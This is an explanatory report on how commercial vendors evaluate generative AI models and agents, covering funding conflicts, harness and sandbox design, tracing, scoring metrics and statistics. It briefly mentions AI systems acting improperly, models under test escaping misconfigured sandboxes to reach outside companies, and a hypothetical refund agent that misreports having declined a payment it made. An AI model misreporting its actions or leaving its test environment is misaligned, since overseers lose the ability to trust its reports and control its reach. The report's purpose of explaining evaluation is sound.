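# Commercial evaluation of generative AI models and agents: what the test stacks measure, how vendors differ, and how independent they are

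## What evaluation vendors do and who pays them

Evaluation vendors are companies and institutes that supply tests, testing software or test results for generative AI. Generative AI is software that learns patterns from existing text, images or code and produces new material of the same kind. Its best-known form is the large language model, which works mainly with text. The vendors' customers include the companies that build models, the far more numerous organisations that use them, and governments. Vendors may be businesses or non-profits.

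Evaluation exists because nobody can deduce everything a model will do from the way it is made. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, reports that even the companies that build general-purpose models often cannot predict which capabilities will appear. So people give the model tasks and examine the results. *Why Evaluate Large Language Models?*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists the uses of evaluation: finding out which tasks a model suits, following the progress of the field, and judging risk. A company choosing software cares mostly about whether the model suits the job, while a security agency may care only about the risk.

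### Model, system and agent

Suppose a bank wants software to answer its customers' messages. It rents a model over the internet from the developer, the company that built it. The model takes in text and returns text, but on its own it can't reliably answer questions about the bank's fees. The bank's engineers add written instructions, a search over the bank's policy documents, a filter that stops certain replies, and a chat window. Bengio and colleagues call such a combination of a model with other components a system.

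So far the software only talks. Once the engineers let it look up an account, freeze a lost card and refund a fee, it becomes an agent, meaning software that takes several steps and uses tools to finish a task. Bengio and colleagues add that an agent does this with little or no human oversight. Its mistakes can then do more harm. A wrong sentence about an overdraft fee brings the bank a complaint, but a wrong refund moves money, and an agent may issue the same refund a thousand times before anybody looks.

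A score applies only to what was tested. The developer may publish excellent results for its model's refusal to disclose personal data, but those results could easily come from conversations in which the model had no personal data to disclose. The bank's agent has access to customers' data, and someone who knows a customer's date of birth will eventually ask it for that customer's balance. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford University who works on AI evaluation, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that each widening of the test, from model to system to several agents together, adds sources of variance. In the bank's case, the search might return last year's fee schedule, or the filter might block a correct answer.

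Agent makers publish little that helps buyers evaluate their products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed products, found that nearly all the agents it covered run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and that the makers of only four provide safety evaluations specific to the agent. For 135 of the survey's 240 safety-related entries, the researchers found no public information. Makers may well test their agents without publishing the results. Still, a bank comparing support agents will often have the developer's figures for the underlying model but none for the agent itself.

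### Tests, evaluations and audits

A test is a task with a rule for success. For example, a tester plays a customer who asks a bank's agent to refund a £35 fee. The bank's rules allow one such refund a year, and this customer has already had it. The agent passes if it declines, gives the right reason and leaves the account unchanged.

Bengio and colleagues define an evaluation as a systematic assessment of a model's or system's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts. For the bank, that might mean running two hundred such conversations, each several times because a model can answer the same message differently, and then judging what the scores imply for the launch. An evaluation stack is the software and people that turn those conversations into a reported number. A benchmark is a standard, fixed set of tasks that testers use to compare one system with another. Red-teaming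 is the search for failures, for instance by posing as the bank's own IT department to talk the agent into unlocking an account.

An audit, in the definition Bengio and colleagues use, is a formal review of whether an organisation or system conforms to relevant standards, policies or procedures. The bank's auditor would check whether the bank ran the evaluation its own policy requires, whether anybody acted on the failures, and whether the version now talking to customers is the one that was tested. The bank could fail the audit even if its agent scored well in the evaluation.

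Writers define "audit" differently. Under Bengio and colleagues' definition, an organisation can audit itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "frontier AI auditing" only for reviews by outsiders with deep access to non-public information, and only of developers whose systems are at most a year behind the state of the art. It also separates verification (confirming that a specific claim is true) from evaluation (measuring or characterising something), and uses "assessment" for both. Journalists use the terms more loosely. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes evaluators as professionals who "audit systems on behalf of the companies that create them", while CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) says their main role is to assess what models can do and flag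 bad behaviour. The word "audited" on a product page could therefore mean a two-week review of company records or an afternoon of adversarial prompts.

### Who pays, and who gains from a good score

Brundage and colleagues count a company as a developer if it trains models from scratch or significantly extends what an existing model can do. The bank does neither, so it is a deployer, an organisation that uses someone else's model in its own product or work. Often there is a third company between the developer and the bank, a software firm that builds support agents on a rented model and sells them to banks. That firm is also a deployer, but to the bank it is the maker of the product under test.

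The readers of the result may be the bank's purchasing committee, a regulator, or a customer wondering whether to trust the chatbot. Brundage and colleagues add investors and also insurers, some of which already exclude AI-related harm from their cover because they lack usable information about the risk. Most of these readers did not commission the test, and few could repeat it.

In the deployer-pays pattern, a bank with two models on its shortlist pays a vendor, through a software subscription or a fee for a piece of work, to find out which one handles its customers better. Both developers want a high score, but neither is the vendor's client. The bank bears the consequences of the model's mistakes, so an inflated score harms it, and a vendor that approves a bad model can expect to lose the account when the model mishandles refunds. The interests of the vendor and the bank therefore align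 fairly well. However, a manager at the bank who promised the board a working agent by spring also wants a good score, and she may have picked the vendor. A vendor that also sells filters or monitoring has an incentive to exaggerate problems, since it earns more when its tests find them.

In the developer-pays pattern, a developer hires the vendor to test its own model. A good score helps the developer sell the model, release it on schedule and reassure officials. The vendor's next contract depends on the company whose model it has just scored, and the people who rely on the score have no part in the deal. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, entered such an arrangement on 18 September 2026, when it named the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models from inside the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will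 fund the work directly, and that the same announcement says the money should come from pooled or government sources, neither of which exists yet.

Developers have legitimate reasons to pay for evaluations that find faults. Brundage and colleagues mention catching faults before they become costly incidents, winning over cautious customers, and having evidence to show a court. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on standards for such assessments, told NPR that developers ordinarily test, fix and test again before deciding whether to release. A developer that learns privately that its model leaks account data can repair the model, but it loses customers if the same finding appears in a public report. If payment distorts anything, it is most likely which tests the public report includes, when the report appears, and how it words the failures.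 Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can already substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. These incentives and opportunities do not show that any particular vendor has shaded a result.

The same organisation can move from one pattern to the other without signing a new contract. When the bank pays for an evaluation of its agent to decide whether to launch, it wants an accurate result. When it sends that report to its regulator to support the launch, it has paid for a score on its own product and gains from a high one. The software firm that pays a vendor to test its support agent, then shows banks the certificate, was in the developer's position from the start. The payer's position depends on whether it owns the system under test and wants someone else to believe the result.

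METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian non-profit that measures what the most capable models can do, says it accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. It still needs developers' consent to examine their unreleased models, and has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

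### Where "test and evaluation" comes from

Many vendors describe their work as "test and evaluation", or T&E. The phrase is older than generative AI and comes from engineering, especially military procurement, where testers run a radio or an aircraft under set conditions and evaluators decide whether the results meet the need. Engineers divide the work into verification and validation, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies the same division to AI. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification. Validation checks whether it meets the needs of users, developers or society. If the bank's specification says that the agent must refuse every second refund, and it does, verification succeeds. If that rule punishes customers whom the bank charged twice by mistake, validation fails, and tests against the specification will not reveal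 the problem.

Scale AI, a San Francisco company known for supplying training data to AI developers, did much to attach the phrase "test and evaluation" to language models. In August 2023 it launched a testing product for both builders and buyers of AI. Scale said in the launch post that AI had no standard for test and evaluation. It also said OpenAI was already using the product for red-teaming. The same month, visitors to the DEF CON hacking convention used Scale's platform to attack models from eight companies. The White House had announced Scale's selection for the event in May.

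*Test and Evaluation Vision*, Scale AI's longer statement of its approach, lists five "axes of ability" for judging a model: instruction following, creativity, responsibility (whether the model keeps to its design constraints, such as avoiding bias), reasoning and factuality. It divides the work into three continuing activities. In model evaluation, people and automated checks compare each new version with the last on a static set of prompts, experts explore strengths and weaknesses at major checkpoints, and a battery of standard tests is used to certify the model shortly before release. In monitoring, automated systems review all or a sample of live responses and pass anything odd to a human expert. In red-teaming, testers attack the model, then record the attacks and reuse them against later versions.

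Some of this is dated, because all five axes describe the quality of what a model writes and none covers whether an agent picked the right account or stopped when it should have. Other parts have lasted better. Scale argued that the right balance between helpfulness and harmlessness depends on the use, so a homework helper for children and a model for military planning need different pass marks. It also wanted a third party to certify companies' AI products at regular intervals, much as outside firms certify information security. Finally, it described four groups (developers, government, enterprises, and the third parties that serve all of them) and placed itself in the last, selling to each of the other three.

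The phrase soon returned to the defence world, now applied to language models. In February 2024 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Scale AI a one-year contract to develop a trustworthy way of testing models that might support military planning, as DefenseScoop (2024) reported. In its press release, Scale promised benchmark tests for the department's own uses and called itself the leading test and evaluation partner of frontier AI companies. In testimony to Congress, it claimed to fine-tune, red-team or test nearly all the leading frontier models. Fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples, so the claim implies that Scale helps to build models as well as test them.

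### The market in late 2026

By autumn 2026, evaluation vendors fall into two fairly distinct groups. One sells tools and services to deployers like the bank, whose engineers want to write tests, rerun them whenever the model or its instructions change, and monitor live conversations. Deployers pay for most of this, and the results mostly stay inside the company.

The other half tests the most capable models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. Its evaluators check whether a model can break into computer systems or help with biological weapons, and whether it lies or does things nobody assigned. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent checks on AI companies, told NPR that there are a few dozen such organisations worldwide. CNBC names METR, Apollo Research and Transluce among them and notes that most are non-profits.

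Demand for evaluation vendors jumped in September 2026. After a series of incidents in which AI systems acted improperly, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document that includes a voluntary pledge to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. No law requires them to do so; the European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers use third-party evaluators but does not require it, NPR reports. The document also leaves open who will pay the evaluators. "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" asked Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, in a CNBC interview.

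A few vendors work in both halves. Scale has done so since 2023. Accenture is a newer and larger case. In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 of the firm's staff would train on Claude to bring it into client companies. Nine months later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would red-team Claude and test its safeguards. A bank that hires Accenture to bring Claude into its customer support would therefore be taking advice from a firm that Anthropic pays to find Claude's faults. On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation work, more than 100 researchers and practitioners signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that would bar evaluators with other significant commercial business with the developer. Bak-Coleman (2026),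 in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, questions where the Forum's own members get their money.

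## The parts of an evaluation stack

An evaluation stack has eight parts. In the bank's test, a customer asks for a second £35 refund although the rules allow only one a year. To score how the agent handles that request, a tester needs a task set, a harness, a test environment, a trace, a scorer, an aggregation method and a report. The eighth part is monitoring live conversations, which the bank has to do after launch.

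Testers can get several of the parts for free. The UK government's AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs develop *Inspect*, an open-source framework for writing and running evaluations of language models. It comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations and works with models from over 20 providers. Each evaluation combines a dataset, a "solver" that produces answers, and a scorer that grades them. The solver performs many of the functions of a harness.

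### Task set and harness

A task set lists the questions or jobs for the system and what counts as success on each. People who know the bank's policy supply the content, which goes into a table. In Inspect, each row typically has an input, such as the customer's message, and a target, which is the ideal answer or guidance for grading. The refund row would need the message, an account history that includes the earlier refund, and the expected outcome, which is no payment and a correct explanation.

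To write the target, the task writer has to decide what the policy means. If a customer had a refund in December and asks for another in January, "one a year" allows the payment if it means a calendar year and forbids it if it means twelve months. A task writer who picks the wrong reading will mark a correct agent as wrong. Task writers also tend to invent customers who state one problem in a full sentence. Real customers complain about two fees at once and get the date wrong, so an agent that does well on the invented ones may not be ready for them.

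The harness runs a model on a task and produces a finished attempt. It sends the model the customer's message and the bank's instructions, runs the account look-up when the model requests it, returns the result, and keeps the conversation history until the model gives its final answer. Inspect's built-in agent runs this kind of loop. In one of the tutorial's examples, a hacking exercise in which the model must find a hidden string of text, the harness allows up to three attempts and stops after 30 messages.

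Settings like these can change a score a lot. Suppose an agent handles a refund correctly 60% of the time and its attempts are independent. With three attempts, it will succeed at least once 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³). Retries are reasonable when an agent is solving a puzzle, but a bank that has paid a refund by mistake may not get the money back, so its test should allow only one attempt. A message limit can lower the score. If the agent needs 35 messages to check a confused customer's identity, a limit of 30 cuts it off, and the tester records a failure that would not have happened with a real customer.

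The best choice is usually the harness that customers will use. Inspect can run finished products, such as the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI, as well as agents built from its own components. The bank could therefore test its support agent with its real instructions, search and filter.

### The test environment

The test environment is the isolated computer setting in which the agent acts. The tester sets up a starting state, such as an invented customer, her transactions and a simulated refund tool, and gets back the state the agent leaves behind. Inspect can run an agent's commands in a sandbox, such as a Docker container, to separate them from the rest of the computer. It can also limit each run's messages, time, cost and tokens (the chunks of text that models process).

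Some faults in the environment look like faults in the agent. Suppose the task set also includes a customer who does qualify for a refund, and the tester runs that task five times without resetting the environment. The first refund stays on the account, so the customer is no longer eligible. The agent rightly declines in the other four runs, and the scorer marks it wrong each time. Other faults hide the agent's mistakes. If the stand-in refund tool always works, the test can't show whether the agent would retry and pay twice when the live payment system pays a refund but fails to confirm it.

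The most serious fault is a gap in the isolation. In 2026, models under test reached real companies that had no part in the testing, because evaluators had misconfigured the evaluations. The evaluation vendor Irregular ran some of these tests for Meta and Google.

More than one party can be responsible in such a case. Whoever builds the environment decides what the agent can reach, so a misconfiguration is primarily the evaluator's error. But the developer chose the vendor and supplied the model, and may also have specified the set-up. A contract for this work should name the person who checks the isolation before the first run and the person who can stop the test. The score also becomes less valid when an agent leaves its environment, because the run no longer measures the task the tester designed.

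### The trace

While the agent works, software records its messages, tool calls and their results in order, in a record called the trace. Testers need the trace because an agent's account of its actions can be wrong. The refund agent might write "I've declined your request" after it has already issued the refund, and only the record of the tool call would show the payment.

Many companies produce such records using OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for the data that software emits about its own operation. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists standard field names for the agent, the messages, the arguments and results of each tool call, the tokens used, and the scores that an evaluator assigns afterwards. *Tracing*, a guide by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare for people who build agents on its service, defines a trace as one request to an agent and its reply,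 and a "span" as a timed operation within the trace. For the refund, an outer span would cover the whole turn, and nested spans would cover the model's decision to check the account, the look-up, and the model's reply.

A bank that has switched tracing on may still lack the evidence it needs. According to OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, the records include the full text of prompts, tool calls and results only when someone opts in. That text often contains personal data, which is a good reason to leave it out, but there is little reason to do so in a test with invented customers. Software makers also choose different defaults. Cloudflare's guide describes two integrations: Think stores messages and tool results only if the engineer asks for them, while Flue stores them unless the engineer turns this off. With Think's default, the bank would learn that its agent called the refund tool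 and how long the call took, but not how much it paid or to whom.

The format is still changing. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has the status "Development" and tells existing integrations not to change the version they produce by default, so two products that both support the conventions may use different field names. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August. Wang writes for TrueFoundry, which sells software that sits between applications and models, and notes that such software records only the traffic that passes through it. If the bank's agent reads the fee schedule from a local file, that step will be missing unless the engineers record it separately.

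Connecting the parts therefore takes work. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) says that fitting the conventions to each new agent framework takes substantial engineering time. It describes an experiment in which AI agents do much of the job and engineers review the plan and the code.

Commercial platforms handle some of this work. Arize's platform for debugging and evaluating AI systems, Arize AX, accepts records in OpenTelemetry's format and converts them on arrival to another format, OpenInference, so the customer needs no conversion software. Arize says it performs the "supported" mapping, so a bank that adds its own fields should check that they survive the conversion. AI developers have also begun to supply traces directly. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026)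 reports that Anthropic added OpenTelemetry export to its platform in October as a public beta.

### Scorer and aggregation

A scorer compares the agent's output, and often the trace and the final state of the environment, with the target and returns a score. In the refund example, a short program can check that no payment left the account. A program can't as easily check whether the agent gave the right reason, so a person or a judge model (a language model used as a scorer) has to read the reply.

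Simple scoring programs can easily pass a wrong answer by accident. One of Inspect's scorers passes any answer that contains the target text, which works well when the agent must find a secret string. If the bank looked for the words "already had a refund", it would pass an agent that wrote "You've already had a refund this year, but I'll make an exception." Judge models have faults too. According to Inspect's tutorial, one built-in scorer uses the model being evaluated as the judge unless the tester names another, so if the bank kept the default, each candidate would grade its own answers.

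Scores can also lose their meaning when they move between systems. OpenTelemetry's field list has separate entries for the score and a readable label because a score of 1 could mean "relevant" in one system and "not relevant" in another. As Wang stresses, OpenTelemetry only carries the score, and some other program or person has to produce it.

Aggregation turns the individual marks into a summary, usually a pass rate. If the agent passes 160 of 200 tasks, its pass rate is 80%. Another 200 tasks of the same kind would probably give a slightly different figure, and the standard error, which Inspect can report next to the pass rate, estimates how much it would vary. For a pass rate *p* on *n* independent tasks, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or about 2.8 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or 5.5 points either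 way, so the agent's true pass rate on tasks like these could plausibly be anywhere from 74.5% to 85.5%.

If a rival agent scores 85% on a different 200 tasks, the margin on the difference is about 7.4 points, so the rival's five-point lead could easily be luck. Giving both agents the same tasks and comparing their results task by task usually narrows that margin. Adding tasks narrows it only slowly, and the bank would need about 1,540 tasks to get the margin on an 80% pass rate down to two points.

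Repeating the same tasks narrows the margin of error less than adding new ones. Five runs of each of the 200 tasks give 1,000 marks, but an agent that misreads the twelve-month rule will probably misread it all five times. The margin would be 2.5 points for 1,000 independent tasks. If half the variation in marks comes from differences in task difficulty and half from chance in the agent's replies, the margin for the repeated runs is about 4.3 points.

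A wrong target or a careless average can cause errors that these margins don't include. If 160 of the 200 tasks involve customers who deserve a refund and 40 involve customers who don't, an agent that approves every request scores exactly 80%. The bank needs the pass rate for each group, and each rate has a wider margin because it is based on fewer tasks. Crashed runs can also change the reported pass rate. If the network fails in ten runs and the agent passes 152 of the other 190, the tester can report 80% by leaving out the crashes or 76% by counting them as failures.

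### Report and monitoring

The tester puts the summary and the test conditions into a report, which readers use to make decisions such as whether to launch. For the refund agent, "80%" means little without the number of tasks and attempts, the treatment of crashes, the scorer, the harness and the exact model. Even the model's name can be ambiguous. OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the model that the software requested (for example, "gpt-4") and the model that responded (for example, "gpt-4-0613"). If the report gives only the requested name, a reader may not be able to tell whether the developer has since changed the model behind it.

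Once customers are using the agent, monitoring takes in live traces and produces warnings, along with examples that engineers can turn into new tasks. Live conversations have no target, because nobody wrote down in advance whether a given customer deserved a refund, so monitoring software relies on measures that don't need one. *Agent Tracing*, a product page from the error-tracking company Sentry, lists error rates for each tool, delays and costs. It gives the example of a tool that fails 5% of the time and so spoils one agent run in 20. That is true if each run uses the tool once, but if each run uses it three times and the failures are independent, about one run in seven will have a failure.

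A tool can also work perfectly while the agent misuses it. For example, a refund to the wrong customer will appear as a success on a chart of tool errors. A person or judge model has to read conversations to catch such mistakes, and reading only a small sample misses rare ones. Suppose a fault affects one conversation in 10,000 and the bank reviews a random 1%. Over 100,000 conversations, the fault will affect about ten, and reviewers will have roughly a one-in-ten chance of seeing any of them. The bank could instead review every conversation that ends in a refund, which costs more but focuses the review on conversations where a mistake can lose money.

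### Can testers swap the parts freely?

The parts are fairly interchangeable as software. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai*, the technical reference for Inspect, shows the tasks, model, solver and sandbox as separate settings of one command, so a tester can replace any one without changing the others. But scores from before and after the replacement may not be comparable, and ARC-AGI-3 shows how far apart they can be.

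ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks. The system gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on whether it finishes and how many actions it needs compared with people.

In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to the official harness. The model works out each move in private reasoning text, which the harness discarded after every action. The model kept a list of its past moves and some brief notes but lost the plans behind them. When the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

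OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and replacing the deletion of old messages with compaction, which summarises a long history so the model can continue from the summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

In September ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model, in two harnesses and published both sets of results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and uses compaction. ARC Prize ran Astra at six reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts. The table gives its scores on the semi-private games, the gap between the two harnesses in percentage points, and the cost of each run to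 the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Gap (points) | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
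| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At the max setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, a gap of about 36 points. The effort setting mattered a lot in the Standard harness but hardly mattered in the Provider Adapter harness. Even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter harness than its best result in the Standard harness, and it cost less.

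OpenAI benefits from the higher figure and recommends that people comparing models use the settings from its own products. But ARC Prize measured the gain itself by running Astra in both harnesses. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a fair comparison because every developer's model gets the same minimal interface, and it believes a future general AI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Separately, it uses the Provider Adapter harness to measure how well a model does with the memory features its own developer built for it. It now plans to publish both results, with labels.

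The scores soon circulated without their harness labels. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the score as 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people compared that figure with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, and acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage did the same. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

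A score therefore applies to a model at a particular effort setting, in a particular harness, on a particular task set. The most useful score for the bank comes from the set-up it will run. Some companies put a neutral software layer between their agent and the model so that they can switch easily between model developers. If the bank uses such a layer and it discards the model's reasoning between requests, as the Standard harness does, the model may perform much worse than the developer's published score suggests.

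The refund task would probably show a smaller gap, because most refund conversations end after a few messages. ARC-AGI-3 games can run to hundreds of moves, so losing its earlier reasoning hurts a model repeatedly. The bank can move its traces to another platform without changing its scores, as long as the scorer receives the same content. But if a vendor changes the harness between two tests, the bank should rerun the old agent in the new harness before concluding that the agent has improved.

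## The properties vendors say they test

Evaluation vendors say on their product pages that they test whether AI is grounded, relevant, correct, consistent, safe, fair and compliant. To score any of these properties, a vendor needs a rule that a scorer can apply to an answer or a trace. Many vendors publish their rules in technical documentation. Vendors often use the same word for different rules, so a buyer can't compare one vendor's 0.9 with another's without reading both rules.

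### Groundedness

Groundedness is the degree to which the supplied documents support an answer. Many vendors call it faithfulness, and *How to evaluate RAG faithfulness with LLM-as-a-judge*, a guide from the monitoring software maker Langfuse, treats the two words as synonyms. The property matters for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a collection of documents and passes the results to the model with the user's question. The bank's agent does this whenever it looks something up in the bank's policies.

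Suppose a customer asks about getting a £35 overdraft fee refunded. The search finds the refund policy, and the agent's answer makes five claims:

1. The bank refunds one overdraft fee a year.
2. The customer has to ask within 60 days of the charge.
3. The customer can ask through the app.
4. The money arrives within three working days.
5. A customer who disagrees with the bank's final decision can take the complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free.

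The policy document contains the first four claims and doesn't mention the Ombudsman. The fifth claim is true all the same.

Ragas' *Faithfulness*, part of the documentation for a widely used open-source evaluation library, gives this formula:

faithfulness = claims that the retrieved documents support ÷ all claims in the answer

A language model splits the answer into claims and checks whether each one follows from the documents. If four of five claims do, the answer scores 0.8.

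The *Faithfulness* metric in DeepEval, a rival open-source library, uses a fraction that looks the same, but it counts a claim as truthful if the claim does not contradict the documents. The Ombudsman claim contradicts nothing, so the answer scores 1.0. The two libraries' scores differ much more when the search goes wrong. If the search returns a page about mortgages and the agent invents an entire refund policy, nothing in the policy contradicts the page, so the answer scores 1.0 under DeepEval's rule and 0 under Ragas'.

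DeepEval's documentation is inconsistent here. According to the FAQ on the same page, a true claim missing from the documents counts as unfaithful, which is Ragas' rule. Confident AI, the company behind DeepEval, also describes the metric on its commercial platform as a count of claims that the documents support. Engineers who want that behaviour from the library can turn on a setting, off by default, that penalises ambiguous claims. With the setting on, the five-claim answer should score 0.8.

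DeepEval also has a mode in which a separate scoring model, Jev, makes the whole judgement. Jev scores whether the documents support every claim, whether the answer is free of contradictions, and how much of the answer the documents support. The first score has a weight of 2 and the others a weight of 1. If the scores were 0, 1 and 0.8, the overall score would be (2 × 0 + 1 + 0.8) ÷ 4 = 0.45. The default pass mark is 0.5, so an answer that was perfect in another DeepEval mode would fail in this one.

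Other vendors don't use a fraction. Microsoft's *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators (classic)* describes two measures. In one, a judge model rates groundedness from 1 to 5, and 3 is a pass by default. The other, Groundedness Pro, returns true only if the documents support everything in the answer. Databricks' *RetrievalGroundedness judge* returns "no" if the answer contains hallucinations, which include unsupported statements. Splunk's *Context Adherence* gives a value near 1 to an answer that contains only information from the documents, but Splunk publishes no formula for intermediate values.

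| Measure | Rule | Result for the five-claim answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ragas faithfulness | Supported claims ÷ all claims | 0.8 |
| DeepEval faithfulness, default | Claims without a contradiction ÷ all claims | 1.0 |
| DeepEval, ambiguous claims penalised | Ambiguous claims no longer count as truthful | 0.8 |
| DeepEval, Jev only | Weighted mean of three answers | About 0.45 |
| Microsoft Groundedness | Judge's rating from 1 to 5, pass at 3 | Depends on the judge |
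| Microsoft Groundedness Pro | All content grounded | Fail |
| Databricks groundedness | No hallucinations | Fail |

Scoring by the fraction of supported claims treats all claims as equally important, so a made-up refund amount counts the same as a made-up remark about the app. With a pass mark of 0.5, an answer passes even if the documents contradict two of its five claims. An all-or-nothing rule would fail an answer with any of these errors, but it penalizes long answers. If the documents support each claim with a probability of 95%, independently, then an answer with five claims passes 77% of the time and an answer with 20 claims only 36% of the time. The fraction averages 0.95 for both. A bank that changes its agent's instructions to produce longer answers could therefore see its all-or-nothing score fall sharply, even though the agent is no more likely to invent any particular claim.

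### Truth and correctness

An answer is grounded if the documents given to the agent support it, whether or not it is true. The Ombudsman claim is true but ungrounded. If the search returns last year's fee schedule and the agent repeats an old fee from it, the answer is grounded but wrong. LatticeFlow, a company that tests AI systems, separates the two in its documentation. Its faithfulness measure checks the answer only against the documents, while its hallucination measures also check the facts.

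Software has no direct access to the facts, so a "correctness" score has to rely on a substitute, such as a judge model's own knowledge. Splunk sells a score of this kind in the product formerly called Galileo, which it acquired through its parent company, Cisco. The software asks OpenAI's GPT-4o several times to reason about whether an answer is factually accurate, then combines the yes-or-no verdicts into a single true or false. It doesn't check the answer against the bank's documents or a reference answer.

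The Ombudsman claim would probably pass, because it is public knowledge. But GPT-4o has no information on whether this bank gives customers 60 days or 90, so its verdict on the second claim is a guess based on how plausible the number sounds. Splunk recommends the measure for errors that don't relate to any particular document, which are less dangerous for the bank.

The other substitute is a reference answer that somebody wrote in advance. Ragas' *Factual Correctness* breaks both the agent's answer and the reference into claims and counts the overlap in two ways. Precision is the share of the agent's claims that appear in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference's claims that appear in the agent's answer. By default, the score is their harmonic mean, known as F1:

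F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If the reference answer consists of the four claims from the refund policy, the agent's precision is 4/5 and its recall is 4/4, so F1 is 0.89. If the task writer had also mentioned the Ombudsman, F1 would be 1.0. If the writer had instead added a rule that the agent left out, precision and recall would both be 4/5 and F1 would be 0.8. The score changes even though the agent's answer is the same in all three cases and every claim in it is true.

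The count also depends on how finely the software divides the text, which Ragas has settings for. If the third and fourth claims become one ("the customer can ask through the app and the money arrives within three working days"), precision falls from 4/5 to 3/4, although the answer is the same.

Some vendors split or simplify the calculation. Microsoft uses groundedness for precision and a separate rating, response completeness, for recall. Splunk's *Ground Truth Adherence* is a single true-or-false rating of whether the answer is equivalent to the reference, so a judge has to decide whether an answer with an extra true sentence still counts as equivalent.

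Microsoft also offers a word-level measure called F1 Score. According to *Evaluate models, prompts, and agents*, part of the documentation for Microsoft's Visual Studio Code editor, it needs a reference answer but no judge model, so it costs little to run and its scores are repeatable. However, if the reference is "Refunds take three working days" and the agent writes "Refunds take thirty working days", four of the five words match and the word-level F1 is 0.8. Ragas' claim-level F1 would be 0, because the agent's only claim is wrong.

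### Answer relevance

An answer can be true and grounded and still fail to answer the question. Langfuse's *Answer relevance evaluation for LLM applications* describes this as the most common failure in support chatbots and similar systems, with the model responding fluently to a related question or to only half of a two-part question.

Ragas' *Response Relevancy* measures it backwards. A language model reads only the answer and writes three questions that it might be answering. The software then converts those questions and the customer's real question into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and averages their similarity:

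answer relevancy = (1/N) × Σ cos(*E*ᵢ, *E*₀)

Here *E*₀ is the embedding of the real question, *E*ᵢ is the embedding of the *i*th reconstructed question, and N is normally 3. The cosine is close to 1 when two texts have nearly the same meaning. If a customer asks whether she can have a refund and how long it takes, and the agent only tells her how long it takes, the reconstructed questions will all be about timing and the similarity will drop.

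The score is not a percentage of anything. In Ragas' own example, a short, correct answer to the question of when the first Super Bowl was played scores 0.917. Ragas doesn't check facts at this step, so an agent that gave the wrong date in the same words would score about the same. The Ombudsman sentence might slightly lower the score of the bank's agent, since the measure is meant to penalise unnecessary detail.

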